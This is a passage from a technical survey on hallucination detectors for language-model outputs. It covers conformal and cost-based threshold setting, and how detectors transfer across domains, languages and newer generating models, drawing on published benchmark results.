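If there are too few examples (fewer than 19 for a 95% target), k is larger than n and the only safe choice is to flag everything. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the developer might have collected, so the true recall of any one threshold can differ from the target. For a 90% target, the difference is typically six or seven points with 19 examples and about one point with 600. Sinha used about 600 examples and rounded in the direction that weakens the guarantee, but with that many examples the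 effect is only a fraction of a point.

#### What exchangeability requires

The argument about 20 equally likely places assumes that the old and new hallucinated outputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds if they are independent random draws from the same population. A change in the base rate alone doesn't affect the guarantee, because the threshold depends only on hallucinated outputs, but a change in the kind of hallucination can break it.

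Suppose a threshold catches 98% of hallucinations in news summaries and 82% of those in medical summaries. If the labelled hallucinations are half news and half medical, overall recall is the intended 90%. If nine in ten hallucinations later come from medical summaries, recall falls to 83.6%, although the detector does as well as before on each subject.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, address this by giving more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new case, as measured by sentence embeddings. They tested the method on a language model's answers to trivia questions and maths problems, mixed in many proportions. The ordinary method's recall was close to the target on average but varied a lot between mixtures, and the weighted version's recall varied less. The answers had no source text, and the scores measured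 the model's uncertainty, so the test supports the general approach but provides no figures for NLI or embedding detectors.

#### Why the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms

The steps above use no faithful outputs, so the 90% guarantee doesn't limit how many of them are flagged. In the example, a threshold of 0.83 flags none of the faithful outputs if they all score above 0.9, and all of them if they score between 0.6 and 0.8. The guarantee holds in both cases. It also holds for a detector that assigns scores at random, which flags about 90% of all outputs. This is how Sinha's detector could come close to its 95% recall target on two datasets while flagging none of the faithful outputs in one and all of them in the other.

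Reversing the procedure gives a limit on false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) sets thresholds from examples that are not hallucinated, which keeps the false positive rate below a chosen level with high probability. With a single support score, the calculation compares a new output with n faithful ones and flags it if

(1 + number of faithful examples that score as low or lower) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

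With 99 faithful examples and α at 0.05, the detector flags a new output only if at most four of them score as low or lower. This rule does not guarantee any level of recall, so a weak detector could satisfy it while missing nearly every hallucination. Developers therefore need labelled examples of both faithful and hallucinated outputs to judge whether a threshold is acceptable, even though the guarantee requires only faithful ones.

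### Setting the threshold by cost

Which threshold is best depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Write M for the cost of missing a hallucination, F for the cost of a false alarm, and q for the calibrated probability that the source supports an output. Passing the output has an expected cost of (1 − q)M, and flagging it has an expected cost of qF. Flagging is cheaper when

q < M / (M + F).

If a missed hallucination is as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag outputs that are less than 50% likely to be faithful. The threshold rises to 90% if a missed hallucination is nine times as bad, and to 99% if it is 99 times as bad. A hospital that summarises patient records might reasonably flag an output that is 95% likely to be faithful, whereas a service that summarises film reviews would not.

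This formula works only for calibrated scores. With uncalibrated ones, a developer can compare thresholds by counting mistakes on labelled outputs and adjusting the counts to the expected base rate. Suppose a detector has two possible thresholds. The lower one catches 80% of hallucinations and flags 10% of faithful outputs, and the higher one catches 95% and flags 40%. For 10,000 outputs, the numbers of mistakes are:

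| Base rate | Threshold | Missed hallucinations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Lower | 600 | 700 |
| 30% | Higher | 150 | 2,800 |
| 2% | Lower | 40 | 980 |
| 2% | Higher | 10 | 3,920 |

At a base rate of 30%, moving to the higher threshold prevents 450 misses and adds 2,100 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. At 2%, it prevents 30 misses and adds 2,940 false alarms, so a miss has to be more than 98 times as bad.

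Tuning a threshold for balanced accuracy also implies a ratio between the loss from a missed hallucination and the loss from a false alarm, though developers rarely state it. Maximising balanced accuracy minimises total loss only when this ratio, M/F, equals (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate of hallucination. The implied ratio is 2.3 at a base rate of 30% and 49 at 2%.

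## Transfer across subjects, tasks and languages

Developers often have labelled outputs for one kind of text and need a detector for another. A detector tuned on news summaries may have to check contracts, medical notes or answers in Hindi. If it does worse there, the repair depends on what went wrong. Suppose a developer tuned a threshold of 0.5 on news, and the detector gives these invented support scores in three settings:

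| Setting | Faithful outputs | Hallucinated outputs | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.20 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Contracts | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.10 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Medical notes | 0.90, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.35 | 0.5 | 42% |

On contracts, all the scores are lower, but faithful outputs still score above hallucinated ones. The old threshold flags everything, but lowering it to 0.3 restores perfect results, so this is a *threshold failure*. On medical notes, faithful outputs no longer consistently score above hallucinated ones, which is a *ranking failure*. The best threshold, just below 0.9, catches both hallucinated outputs but also flags two of the three faithful ones. To fix this, the developer needs a different detector, a different way of feeding text to the current one, or more training.

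AUROC distinguishes the two failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a study gives no AUROC, re-tuning the threshold gives similar information. For example, the histogram version of SummaC improved greatly after re-tuning on REVEAL, so most of its poor result there was a threshold failure. If accuracy stays low after re-tuning, the failure is in the ranking. A change in F1 or precision may reflect neither failure, because these metrics also depend on the base rate.

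### A transfer test dominated by base rates

*HalluScan* tuned thresholds on one domain and applied them to another. Four small language models each answered 50 questions in each of three domains, giving 200 answers per domain. The "scientific" questions come from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The open-domain questions come from Google searches, and the "commonsense" questions from a school science test. The F1 scores below are averages over six detection methods, with thresholds chosen to maximise F1 on the domain in the left column. The last row is calculated from the base rates.

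| Threshold tuned on | Tested on commonsense | Tested on open-domain | Tested on scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Scientific | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| **Share of answers hallucinated** | **2.5%** | **74%** | **93%** |
| **F1 from flagging everything** | **0.05** | **0.85** | **0.96** |

The high scores of thresholds transferred between the open-domain and scientific questions are not evidence of successful transfer, because flagging every answer would score higher in both domains. On the commonsense questions, transferred thresholds scored 0.06, mostly because only 5 of the 200 answers were hallucinated. Flagging every answer there would score 0.05. *HalluScan* also attributes the difference between domains mainly to class frequencies.

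On the scientific questions, flagging everything would have given an F1 of about 0.96, but the average F1 was 0.85 even with thresholds tuned for F1 on those questions. The threshold search probably did not include values extreme enough to flag everything for every method.

Three of the six methods use entailment. One is the claim-by-claim check described earlier, which uses similarity only to find the relevant passage. Another retrieves outside passages and checks claims against them. The third, semantic entropy, uses an NLI model to group sampled answers by meaning, so it needs no source. The remaining methods compare sampled answers or ask a language model for a judgement. None of the six uses the similarity between source and output as its score. The averages in the table are weak evidence about any single method.

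The separate results for the first NLI method do show a ranking problem. Its AUROC was 0.62 on the scientific questions and 0.41 on the open-domain ones, where it ordered answers slightly worse than chance. Only 14 scientific answers were faithful, so the 0.62 has a margin of error of about 0.14. The average risk score in *HalluScan* was about 0.9, which means the model found little support for almost anything. This is evidence against the paper's suggestion that the model gives high entailment scores to any fluent text. A simpler explanation for the poor ranking is that TruthfulQA and the school science test have no source passages for an entailment model to check answers against, and their labels record whether an answer is correct rather than whether a source supports it.

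### One NLI model on three tasks

Faujdar and Kadvani provide a cleaner comparison because they ran one NLI model on all three HaluEval tasks, kept the classes balanced and re-tuned the threshold for each task. The model's AUROC was 0.795 for question answering, 0.713 for dialogue and 0.567 for summaries, so it ranked hallucinated summaries against faithful ones only slightly better than chance.

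Much of it came from the way they had fed text to the model. The premise contained only the first 800 characters of the source, while half of the articles behind the summaries were longer than 3,458 characters. A statement based on the end of an article therefore had no support in the text that the model received. They tried other lengths and then a version of SummaC's method, in which the model compares each summary sentence with every 800-character chunk:

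| Source text given to the NLI model | AUROC on summaries |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| Chunks, then minimum over summary sentences | 0.633 |
| Chunks, then mean over summary sentences | 0.683 |

The drop at 3,200 characters probably occurs because a premise of that length typically exceeds the model's configured limit of 512 tokens. Chunking recovered about half of the gap between summaries and question answering without new labels or training, though it needed about 20 times as many model runs. Part of the apparent failure to transfer to a new task therefore came from the model's difficulty with long sources.

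Errors on question answering also depended on the form of the text. The model wrongly flagged very short correct answers, such as "two" or "Queen Margrethe II", which are not statements that a passage can entail. A developer could avoid some of these errors by combining the question and answer into a full sentence before scoring, as in AlignScore's training data.

Embedding similarity transferred worse, because higher similarity did not even indicate better support. If higher cosine similarity were treated as better support, the AUROC would be 0.26 on question answering, 0.34 on dialogue and 0.47 on summaries. Faujdar and Kadvani knew that HaluEval's invented answers often resemble the source more than the correct ones do, so they counted high similarity as evidence of hallucination. Adding this measure to the NLI score raised AUROC on question answering from 0.795 to 0.873. The combination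 would be risky on other data. In the swapped answers that Sinha tested, for example, the hallucinated outputs were less similar to the source than the correct ones, so a detector set up for HaluEval would have ranked them the wrong way round.

### Training data in the 2024 tests

*Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) was the broadest test of transfer that year, comparing detectors on 22 datasets. It covers language models and detectors of that time, so its absolute scores are out of date, but it shows in unusual detail how a detector's ability to rank supported text above unsupported text varies between tests. AlignScore's AUROC was 92.2 (out of 100) on REVEAL, 82.2 on long answers to everyday questions, 70.4 on answers from AI search engines and 57.7 on ExpertQA. No detector, including GPT-3.5, scored above 63.5 on ExpertQA. Because AUROC measures ranking, choosing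 a different threshold would not have raised any of these scores.

On one set, the CNN and Daily Mail summaries in FIB, AlignScore's AUROC was 13.2, far below the 50 expected by chance. Simple word overlap scored 4.7, so the hallucinated summaries must share much more wording with the article than the faithful ones do. Reversing AlignScore's scores would raise its AUROC there to 86.8 but ruin its results almost everywhere else, including on FIB's BBC summaries, where its AUROC was 78.2.

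The study also trained its own detector, a 780-million-parameter version of Flan-T5, on 11 human-labelled datasets. Some of the tests use held-out examples from those datasets, and others cover tasks missing from the training data. Comparing the published results for these two groups gives an idea of how much it helps to train on the datasets used for testing. MiniCheck, a detector of about the same size, serves as a reference for how difficult each group is.

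| Group of tests | Number of tests | Average AUROC, new detector | Average AUROC, MiniCheck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out parts of its training datasets | 7 | 87.1 | 79.7 | +7.4 |
| CNN, Daily Mail and BBC summaries | 8 | 74.0 | 70.4 | +3.7 |
| Claims checked against cited or retrieved text | 5 | 80.8 | 82.8 | −2.0 |
| Dialogue summaries | 4 | 72.4 | 79.3 | −6.9 |
| Other tests | 3 | 76.1 | 72.7 | +3.4 |

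The new detector was about seven points better than MiniCheck on familiar datasets but about seven points worse on dialogue summaries, which the study attributes to the lack of dialogue in the training data. This difference isn't visible in the overall averages, 78.7 for the new detector and 76.7 for MiniCheck, so the detector with the higher average would have been a poor choice for checking meeting summaries. FactCC's results varied similarly when Laban and colleagues tested it on five datasets other than its own.

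The learned weights in SummaC's histogram version seem to have kept most of their ability to rank outputs on LLM-AggreFact. The histogram version beat the untrained one on news summaries in 2022, and it stayed slightly ahead on LLM-AggreFact in the balanced accuracies that *MiniCheck* gives for tuned thresholds. Chen and colleagues report the reverse order on LLM-AggreFact, with 64.7 for the histogram version and 67.3 for the untrained one. Their figures are F1 with supported claims as the positive class, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2022 figures, which are balanced accuracy. The reversal seems to reflect the threshold and the metric.

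### Medicine, finance and law

A change of subject can damage a detector's ranking more severely than a change of task. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) treats detection as NLI with two labels, faithful and hallucinated. Its detector is a DeBERTa-v3 transformer trained on 21,000 examples from HaluEval. The model reads the question, source and output together and returns the probability that the output is hallucinated. On new HaluEval examples, it had an AUROC of 0.977.

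They then tested it on SciFact, a dataset of biomedical claims paired with evidence from research abstracts. They used 693 pairs, in which the evidence either supports or contradicts the claim, and set aside 106 for testing. They also trained three adapted versions on 484 of the other pairs:

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on HaluEval, no adaptation | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
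| DeBERTa-v3 trained on SciFact | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa-v3 trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.472 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT trained on SciFact | 0.764 | 0.627 | 0.808 |

The unadapted detector flagged essentially every claim. Its accuracy equals the share of contradicted claims in the test (37 of 106), and flagging all 106 claims would give exactly the F1 in the table. Moving the threshold would not have helped, because the detector's ranking of claims was hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.515).

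PubMedBERT, a transformer pretrained on biomedical papers instead of general text, was the only adapted model that clearly worked. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it caught 21 of the 37 contradicted claims and wrongly flagged 9 of the 69 supported ones. With so few test examples, its AUROC of 0.808 has a margin of error of about 0.09. Its lead over the general models is too large to be only chance, but the gap between 0.582 and 0.610 is too small to be meaningful.

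Chundru and Biswas conclude that the pretraining text matters most, which may be right, but their comparison can't fully establish it. In a separate experiment, they trained DeBERTa-v3 on about 2,100 HaluEval examples and it reached an F1 of only 0.01, so 484 SciFact examples may have been too few for that model, whatever its vocabulary. They also did not try a DeBERTa model already trained on large NLI datasets such as MNLI, which is what most developers would start from. SciFact is also a narrow test of hallucination detection. People wrote its claims and none of the 693 pairs is neutral, so it doesn't show how well PubMedBERT would catch an invented detail.

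Training on HaluEval probably made the failure worse. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source text from the test examples, the detector's F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.82, and on question answering only from 0.97 to 0.96. It could recognise most of ChatGPT's deliberately wrong answers without the source, and the signs it used are unlikely to appear in biomedical claims. It relied more on the source for summaries, where F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar contrast among five detectors. All had an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval, and one trained on labelled examples reached 0.996, but all scored below 0.7 on naturally occurring hallucinations. F1 alone can't show how much of that drop came from worse ranking.

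#### Background knowledge

Medical text is also difficult because entailment depends on what a reader already knows. *MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example from the dataset MedNLI. The premise reports a creatinine level of "1.7 (baseline 0.5 per old records)", and the hypothesis is that the patient has normal creatinine. Rejecting the hypothesis requires knowing that 1.7 is high. In the logical definition of entailment given earlier, this fact is part of B, the background knowledge that all readers share, only if the readers are clinicians. A general NLI model may lack this knowledge and return "neutral".

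Returning "neutral" too often also lowers the support scores of faithful outputs. If all scores fell by the same amount, this would be a threshold failure. But it probably affects only the claims that need medical knowledge, so faithful claims of this kind would score below simpler hallucinated ones and the ranking would suffer. Pretraining on medical text could supply some of the missing knowledge, which would fit PubMedBERT's result.

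Lamarche and colleagues note that MedNLI's pairs are too short to teach a model about long clinical documents. They built a much larger training set from medical exam questions, clinical notes, trial summaries and MedNLI. To make false statements about clinical notes, for instance, they swapped details of the same type, such as medications, between patients. But many of the exam questions come without a source, so a model trained on them partly learns to judge whether a statement is medically true. It could therefore accept a correct statement that the patient's notes do not support.

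#### Calculated figures

In finance, checking a claim against the source may require arithmetic. Suppose a report lists revenue of $500 million and cost of sales of $188 million, and the output says "gross margin was 62.4%". The claim is faithful, since (500 − 188) / 500 = 0.624, but the source never states that figure. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, report that general NLI fails on ratios and margins even when it has the right passage.

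Their own system sorts claims into six types and checks calculated figures separately. For each of these figures, it picks one of 47 financial formulas, finds the inputs in the source's tables, repeats the calculation and allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding. An 8-billion-parameter language model checks the other claims. On 1,200 answers to financial questions, the system had an F1 of 91.4, compared with 76.3 for Vectara's detector without adaptation.

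To find out how much of the gap was due to a lack of financial data, Guo and colleagues calibrated Vectara's detector on 500 financial examples and fine-tuned another detector, which compares sampled answers, on 1,000. Each gained 5 to 7 points of F1 but stayed 10 to 12 points behind their own system, which puts Vectara's adapted detector at an F1 of about 81. Both adapted detectors also received the evidence that their system retrieved, which may account for part of the gain.

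If calibration changed only how Vectara's scores were converted into decisions, its gain came from correcting the threshold. The remaining gap was largest for calculated figures and for claims that depend on tables. In those cases the scores carry too little information, and moving the threshold would not add any.

For law, *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) provides more than 3,000 claims based on recent appeal court opinions. Its labels ("supported", "refuted" and "not found") match the three NLI classes. Developers could therefore use it to test entailment models directly on legal text, including on additions that SciFact leaves out.

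### Detectors trained in English

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on English text. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) tested MiniCheck-7B, a 7-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck trained only on English, on two sets of labelled outputs. MEMERAG contains answers that language models wrote from Wikipedia articles in five languages. FRANK contains English news summaries, which Alfano and colleagues machine-translated into other languages. The table gives the balanced accuracy, in percent, of MiniCheck-7B and Qwen2.5, a 72-billion-parameter general language model with strong results in many languages.

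| Test and language | MiniCheck-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMERAG, English | 79.1 | 79.6 | 0.5 |
| MEMERAG, Spanish | 73.2 | 81.0 | 7.8 |
| MEMERAG, Hindi | 73.0 | 76.7 | 3.7 |
| MEMERAG, German | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |
| MEMERAG, French | 66.1 | 75.6 | 9.5 |
| FRANK, English | 84.6 | 87.5 | 2.9 |
| FRANK, Italian translation | 81.6 | 85.6 | 4.0 |

MiniCheck-7B nearly matched the much larger model on MEMERAG's English answers but fell behind it in every other language. MEMERAG's questions differ between languages, so some languages may be harder. FRANK avoids this problem by using the same summaries in English and Italian, and MiniCheck-7B lost only three points in Italian. Balanced accuracy at a single threshold doesn't show whether the ranking or the threshold caused the lower scores.

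The ability to judge support seems to carry over from English to some extent. Alfano and colleagues trained several general language models as detectors on artificial examples. They made unfaithful summaries by having a language model rewrite a document to contradict the original and then summarise the rewritten version. Training on English examples alone raised balanced accuracy by an average of 7.8 points across all test languages, compared with 6.2 points for training on mixtures of languages. Gemma 2 9B improved from 69.1% to 81.4% on the Hindi answers after training on English only. These models could already process the other languages, unlike a small English NLI model.

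Other research found that training on many languages works better than training on one. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), researchers translated about 30,000 English training examples into 30 languages. A single detector trained on all of them consistently outperformed separate detectors for each language. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports the same for most of its test languages, including Arabic and Hindi.

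The amount of training data may explain why the two sets of results differ. In the 30-language study, the multilingual detector learned from 30 times as many examples as each of the others. Alfano and colleagues divided a fixed number of documents among the languages, so adding a language meant using less English. Multilingual data therefore seems more useful when it is added to English data than when it replaces it. The detectors in the first two studies mark individual words or phrases as hallucinated, as do those in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), which extends the approach to 30 European languages with artificial errors. Their results may not apply exactly to detectors that score a whole output.

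#### Translating first

A developer can also translate the source and output into English and use an English detector. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) compares this with running a multilingual NLI model on the original text. It reports the percentage of sentence pairs labeled correctly, which measures NLI rather than hallucination detection.

| Method | English | Burmese | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
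| Multilingual DeBERTa, trained on English | 87.2 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 70.0 |
| Translation, then English DeBERTa | 90.5 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 72.1 |

Translating the text into English and using an English model scored two to four points higher than using the multilingual model in each of the three languages. The English model also scored three points higher on English text, so the gain may come more from the stronger model than from the translation. For Burmese and Urdu, training the multilingual model on translated examples worked better still. All the methods did much worse in the three languages than in English.

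Alfano and colleagues got a different result for languages with more training data. They translated the MEMERAG answers and articles into English and tested four general language models on them. For Hindi, accuracy rose for all four models, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. For German, Spanish and French, it fell in 9 of 12 cases, by as much as 5.4 points. Translation can change a number, a name or a tense, so the detector may compare texts that differ from the originals. Translating is probably worthwhile only when the detector works poorly in the original language.

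Some multilingual NLI models, such as the one Gogoulou and colleagues used in the HalluciGen tests, need no translation. Those tests required no threshold, so they can't reveal a threshold failure.

A threshold learned in one language can fail in another. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found this with a different kind of detector, which measures activity inside the language model that wrote the answer. The scores of faithful and hallucinated answers in Urdu were well separated, but a threshold learned from English would have given almost zero accuracy. A developer who saw only that accuracy might discard a detector that needed only a new threshold. Training on a mixture of five languages brought results close to those of detectors trained on each language separately. Entailment scores could shift between languages in a similar way.

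### What adaptation costs

A few hundred labelled outputs from the new setting are enough to find out which failure has occurred. With 300 outputs, 60 of them hallucinated, an AUROC of about 0.80 has a margin of error of roughly 0.06, which is small enough to detect a collapse like the one on SciFact but not a loss of two or three points. If the detector still ranks outputs well, the developer can use the same labels to choose a new threshold without changing the detector. Re-tuning takes almost no computing time, so most of the work is labelling.

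If the ranking is poor, it makes sense to check how the detector receives its text before training anything. Faujdar and Kadvani gained more than 11 points of AUROC on summaries by chunking the source. They needed labels only to set the threshold and measure the result.

Estimates of how many labels retraining needs differ widely. PubMedBERT learned something useful from 484 labels. Chundru and Biswas suggest about 5,000 for a usable detector, because the F1 of DeBERTa-v3 on HaluEval rose from 0.01 with 2,100 examples to 0.70 with 5,300. But flagging everything would score 0.67 on that balanced test, so 0.70 is a low standard. F1 reached 0.82 with half of the 21,000 examples and 0.95 with all of them. The number of labels needed depends on the starting model, and one already trained for NLI or on text about the subject should need fewer.

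CPIL appears to need even less, since Chen and colleagues trained it on only 330 to 500 examples. They report that its average F1 changed little when they trained it on 5% of the available examples instead of 3%. But these examples came from a general collection, so the result doesn't measure adaptation to a new subject. They also tuned the thresholds on development sets with 30,420 labelled examples in total. A developer with only 500 labels would have to divide them between training, choosing a threshold and testing.

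Larger training sets usually get their labels or examples from a language model. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3,200 financial examples to train their 8-billion-parameter model, and used another 8,400 financial NLI examples for the part that matches claims to evidence. MedHal contains 828,974 examples, many with statements that Llama 3.3 wrote. When two doctoral students in medicine checked 400 of these, one judged 86% of the labels correct and the other 96%.

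A 9% error rate in the labels may be tolerable in a large, balanced training set, but it can spoil a small sample used to choose a threshold. If 30 of 300 outputs are hallucinated and 9% of the labels are wrong at random, about 27 of the hallucinated outputs will be labelled correctly and about 24 faithful outputs will be labelled as hallucinated. Nearly half of the outputs labelled as hallucinated would then be faithful, and a developer would be choosing the threshold partly to catch text that the source supports. For a rare kind of error in a specialist subject, it is therefore better to pay an expert to check a few hundred labels carefully than to collect thousands of doubtful ones.

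## Transfer to the outputs of newer language models

A detector can also fail when only the generating model changes. Many of the test sets described so far contain outputs from obsolete models, and newer models may make different mistakes.

### Summarisers of three generations

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, pooled nine human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and sorted its news summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The oldest group contains models that predate the transformer, the middle group contains early transformers such as GPT-2, and the newest contains BART, PEGASUS and T5. Tang and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each detector, dataset and age group, so a simple shift in scores between groups can't explain a drop in accuracy. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. QAFactEval and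 QuestEval compare answers to questions about the source and the summary.

| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail: oldest | Middle | Newest | BBC: oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, maximum then mean | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC, histogram | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
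| ChatGPT, yes-or-no prompt | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, all nine detectors in the study did worse on the newest summaries than on the oldest, by about ten points on average. Tang and colleagues attribute this to obvious errors in the old summaries, such as repetition. The drop did not appear on one-sentence BBC summaries, where several detectors did slightly better on the newest group.

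The age groups use the same news source, but different teams annotated them because they come from different datasets. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that two datasets had labelled differently, so labelling differences could explain some of the drop. The newest CNN and Daily Mail group is small, with 559 test summaries, of which only about a tenth are hallucinated. When Tang and colleagues used one threshold for that whole group instead of one per dataset, the histogram version of SummaC fell from 70.3% to 61.0%, below the simpler version's 64.0%.

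### FaithBench and the effect of choosing hard cases

All of AggreFact's summaries come from models older than ChatGPT. FaithBench, a 2024 dataset, contains summaries of the same 75 articles by ten later language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Annotators labelled hallucinations "unwanted" if they were contradictory or unsupported, "benign" if they were missing from the article but supported by world knowledge, and "questionable" if unclear.

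Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested detectors on the roughly 600 summaries that most annotators had labelled either unwanted or consistent. They scored each summary as a whole and also after a language model had split it into claims. Their tests included two open versions of Vectara's detector, HHEM-1.0 from 2023 and HHEM-2.1-Open from 2024, and TrueTeacher, a detector with 11 billion parameters. These are balanced accuracies in percent:

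| Detector | Whole summary | Split into claims |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 50.5 | 59.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6 | 66.7 |
| AlignScore, base | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| AlignScore, large | 50.3 | 62.8 |
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 55.0 | 61.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 55.7 | 60.1 |
| TrueTeacher | 53.3 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 68.8 | 67.4 |

FaithBench chose articles on which existing detectors disagreed most, so scores near 50% on it don't mean that these detectors guess on ordinary summaries. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on a summary, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies on such summaries must average 50%, however good they are elsewhere. For example, two detectors that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes disagree on 18% of summaries (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and each is right on half of those.

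The effect is weaker in FaithBench because it used more than two detectors and selected whole articles instead of single summaries. But the selection also lowers the scores of detectors that weren't used for it, if they tend to make the same mistakes as those that were. HHEM-2.1-Open, TrueTeacher and GPT-4o were used, which makes the comparison between detectors less fair. Some of HHEM-2.1-Open's 14-point gain from claim splitting may also come from the selection, since splitting changes the verdicts that the selection was based on.

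### RAGTruth's word-level labels

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 2,965 inputs to six models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. They did not select difficult cases. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described businesses from structured data and summarised news articles.

Two annotators labelled each response, marking the exact words that the source did not support. They classed each marked passage as a conflict with the source or as baseless information, and as evident or subtle. For example, one source gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the answer gives 20 to 32 weeks, which the annotators marked as an evident conflict. Statements that were unsupported but possibly true count as hallucinations, with an extra tag so that users can exclude them. The annotators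 agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time, and on the marked passages 78.8% of the time.

RAGTruth's summaries differ from AggreFact's in more than the age of the models that wrote them, but Tamber and colleagues ran the same detectors on both. The AggreFact figures cover only its newest group.

| Detector | Whole summary: AggreFact | Whole summary: RAGTruth | Claims: AggreFact | Claims: RAGTruth |
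|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 78.9 | 53.4 | 76.0 | 66.2 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| AlignScore, large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 73.9 | 67.9 |
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 74.2 | 66.3 | 75.7 | 70.5 |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 56.5 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 74.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 81.6 | 82.6 | 75.9 | 75.7 |

The first five detectors lost between 8 and 26 points on whole summaries, but four of them lost only 5 to 10 on claims. Much of the drop seems to come from the length of the summaries. RAGTruth's summaries average about 110 words, whereas many of AggreFact's are a single sentence, and one score for a long text can hide a single error. HHEM-1.0 is also limited to 512 tokens of source and output together, while RAGTruth's CNN and Daily Mail articles average 648 words.

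Part of the drop may also come from a poorly chosen threshold. In Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, the median score that HHEM-2.1-Open gave to hallucinated RAGTruth summaries was at least 0.643, well above its threshold of 0.5. If faithful summaries mostly score above 0.9, a higher threshold would catch many more hallucinations while wrongly flagging few faithful summaries. Splitting summaries into claims has a similar effect if one failed claim is enough to flag a summary. An AUROC for each dataset, which doesn't depend on the threshold, would show how much of the drop comes from poorer ranking.

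### Vectara's HHEM and its leaderboard

Vectara made the first version of HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) by training a DeBERTa transformer on NLI data and then on FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS. The model is a cross-encoder, and Vectara treats a support score below 0.5 as a likely hallucination.

Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* illustrates the improvement over HHEM-1.0 with a summary of a text about the film *Boyhood*. The text describes the plot without naming the director or writers, but the summary names both. HHEM-1.0 scored the summary 0.98, and HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.26. The newer versions also accept much longer texts. Vectara keeps most details of their training confidential, but Tamber and colleagues disclose that HHEM-2.1-Open was trained on RAGTruth's training set, among others. It still caught only 32% of the hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth's test set, according to Vectara. Its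 published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the faithful ones.

Vectara sells access to a stronger version, HHEM-2.3, and to a tool that corrects hallucinations. In Vectara's own tests, HHEM-2.3 catches at least 76% of RAGTruth's hallucinated summaries at every source length tested, compared with at most 38% for the open version. If HHEM-2.3 was also trained on RAGTruth's training set, its recall on other text could be lower.

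Since November 2023, Vectara has also used HHEM to rank language models by how often they hallucinate. Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes the first ranking, in which each model summarised about a thousand documents. A model's "hallucination rate" was the share of its summaries that HHEM flagged. By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models, and the best ones had become hard to tell apart. Vectara relaunched it late that year with about 7,700 articles, some much longer than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%.

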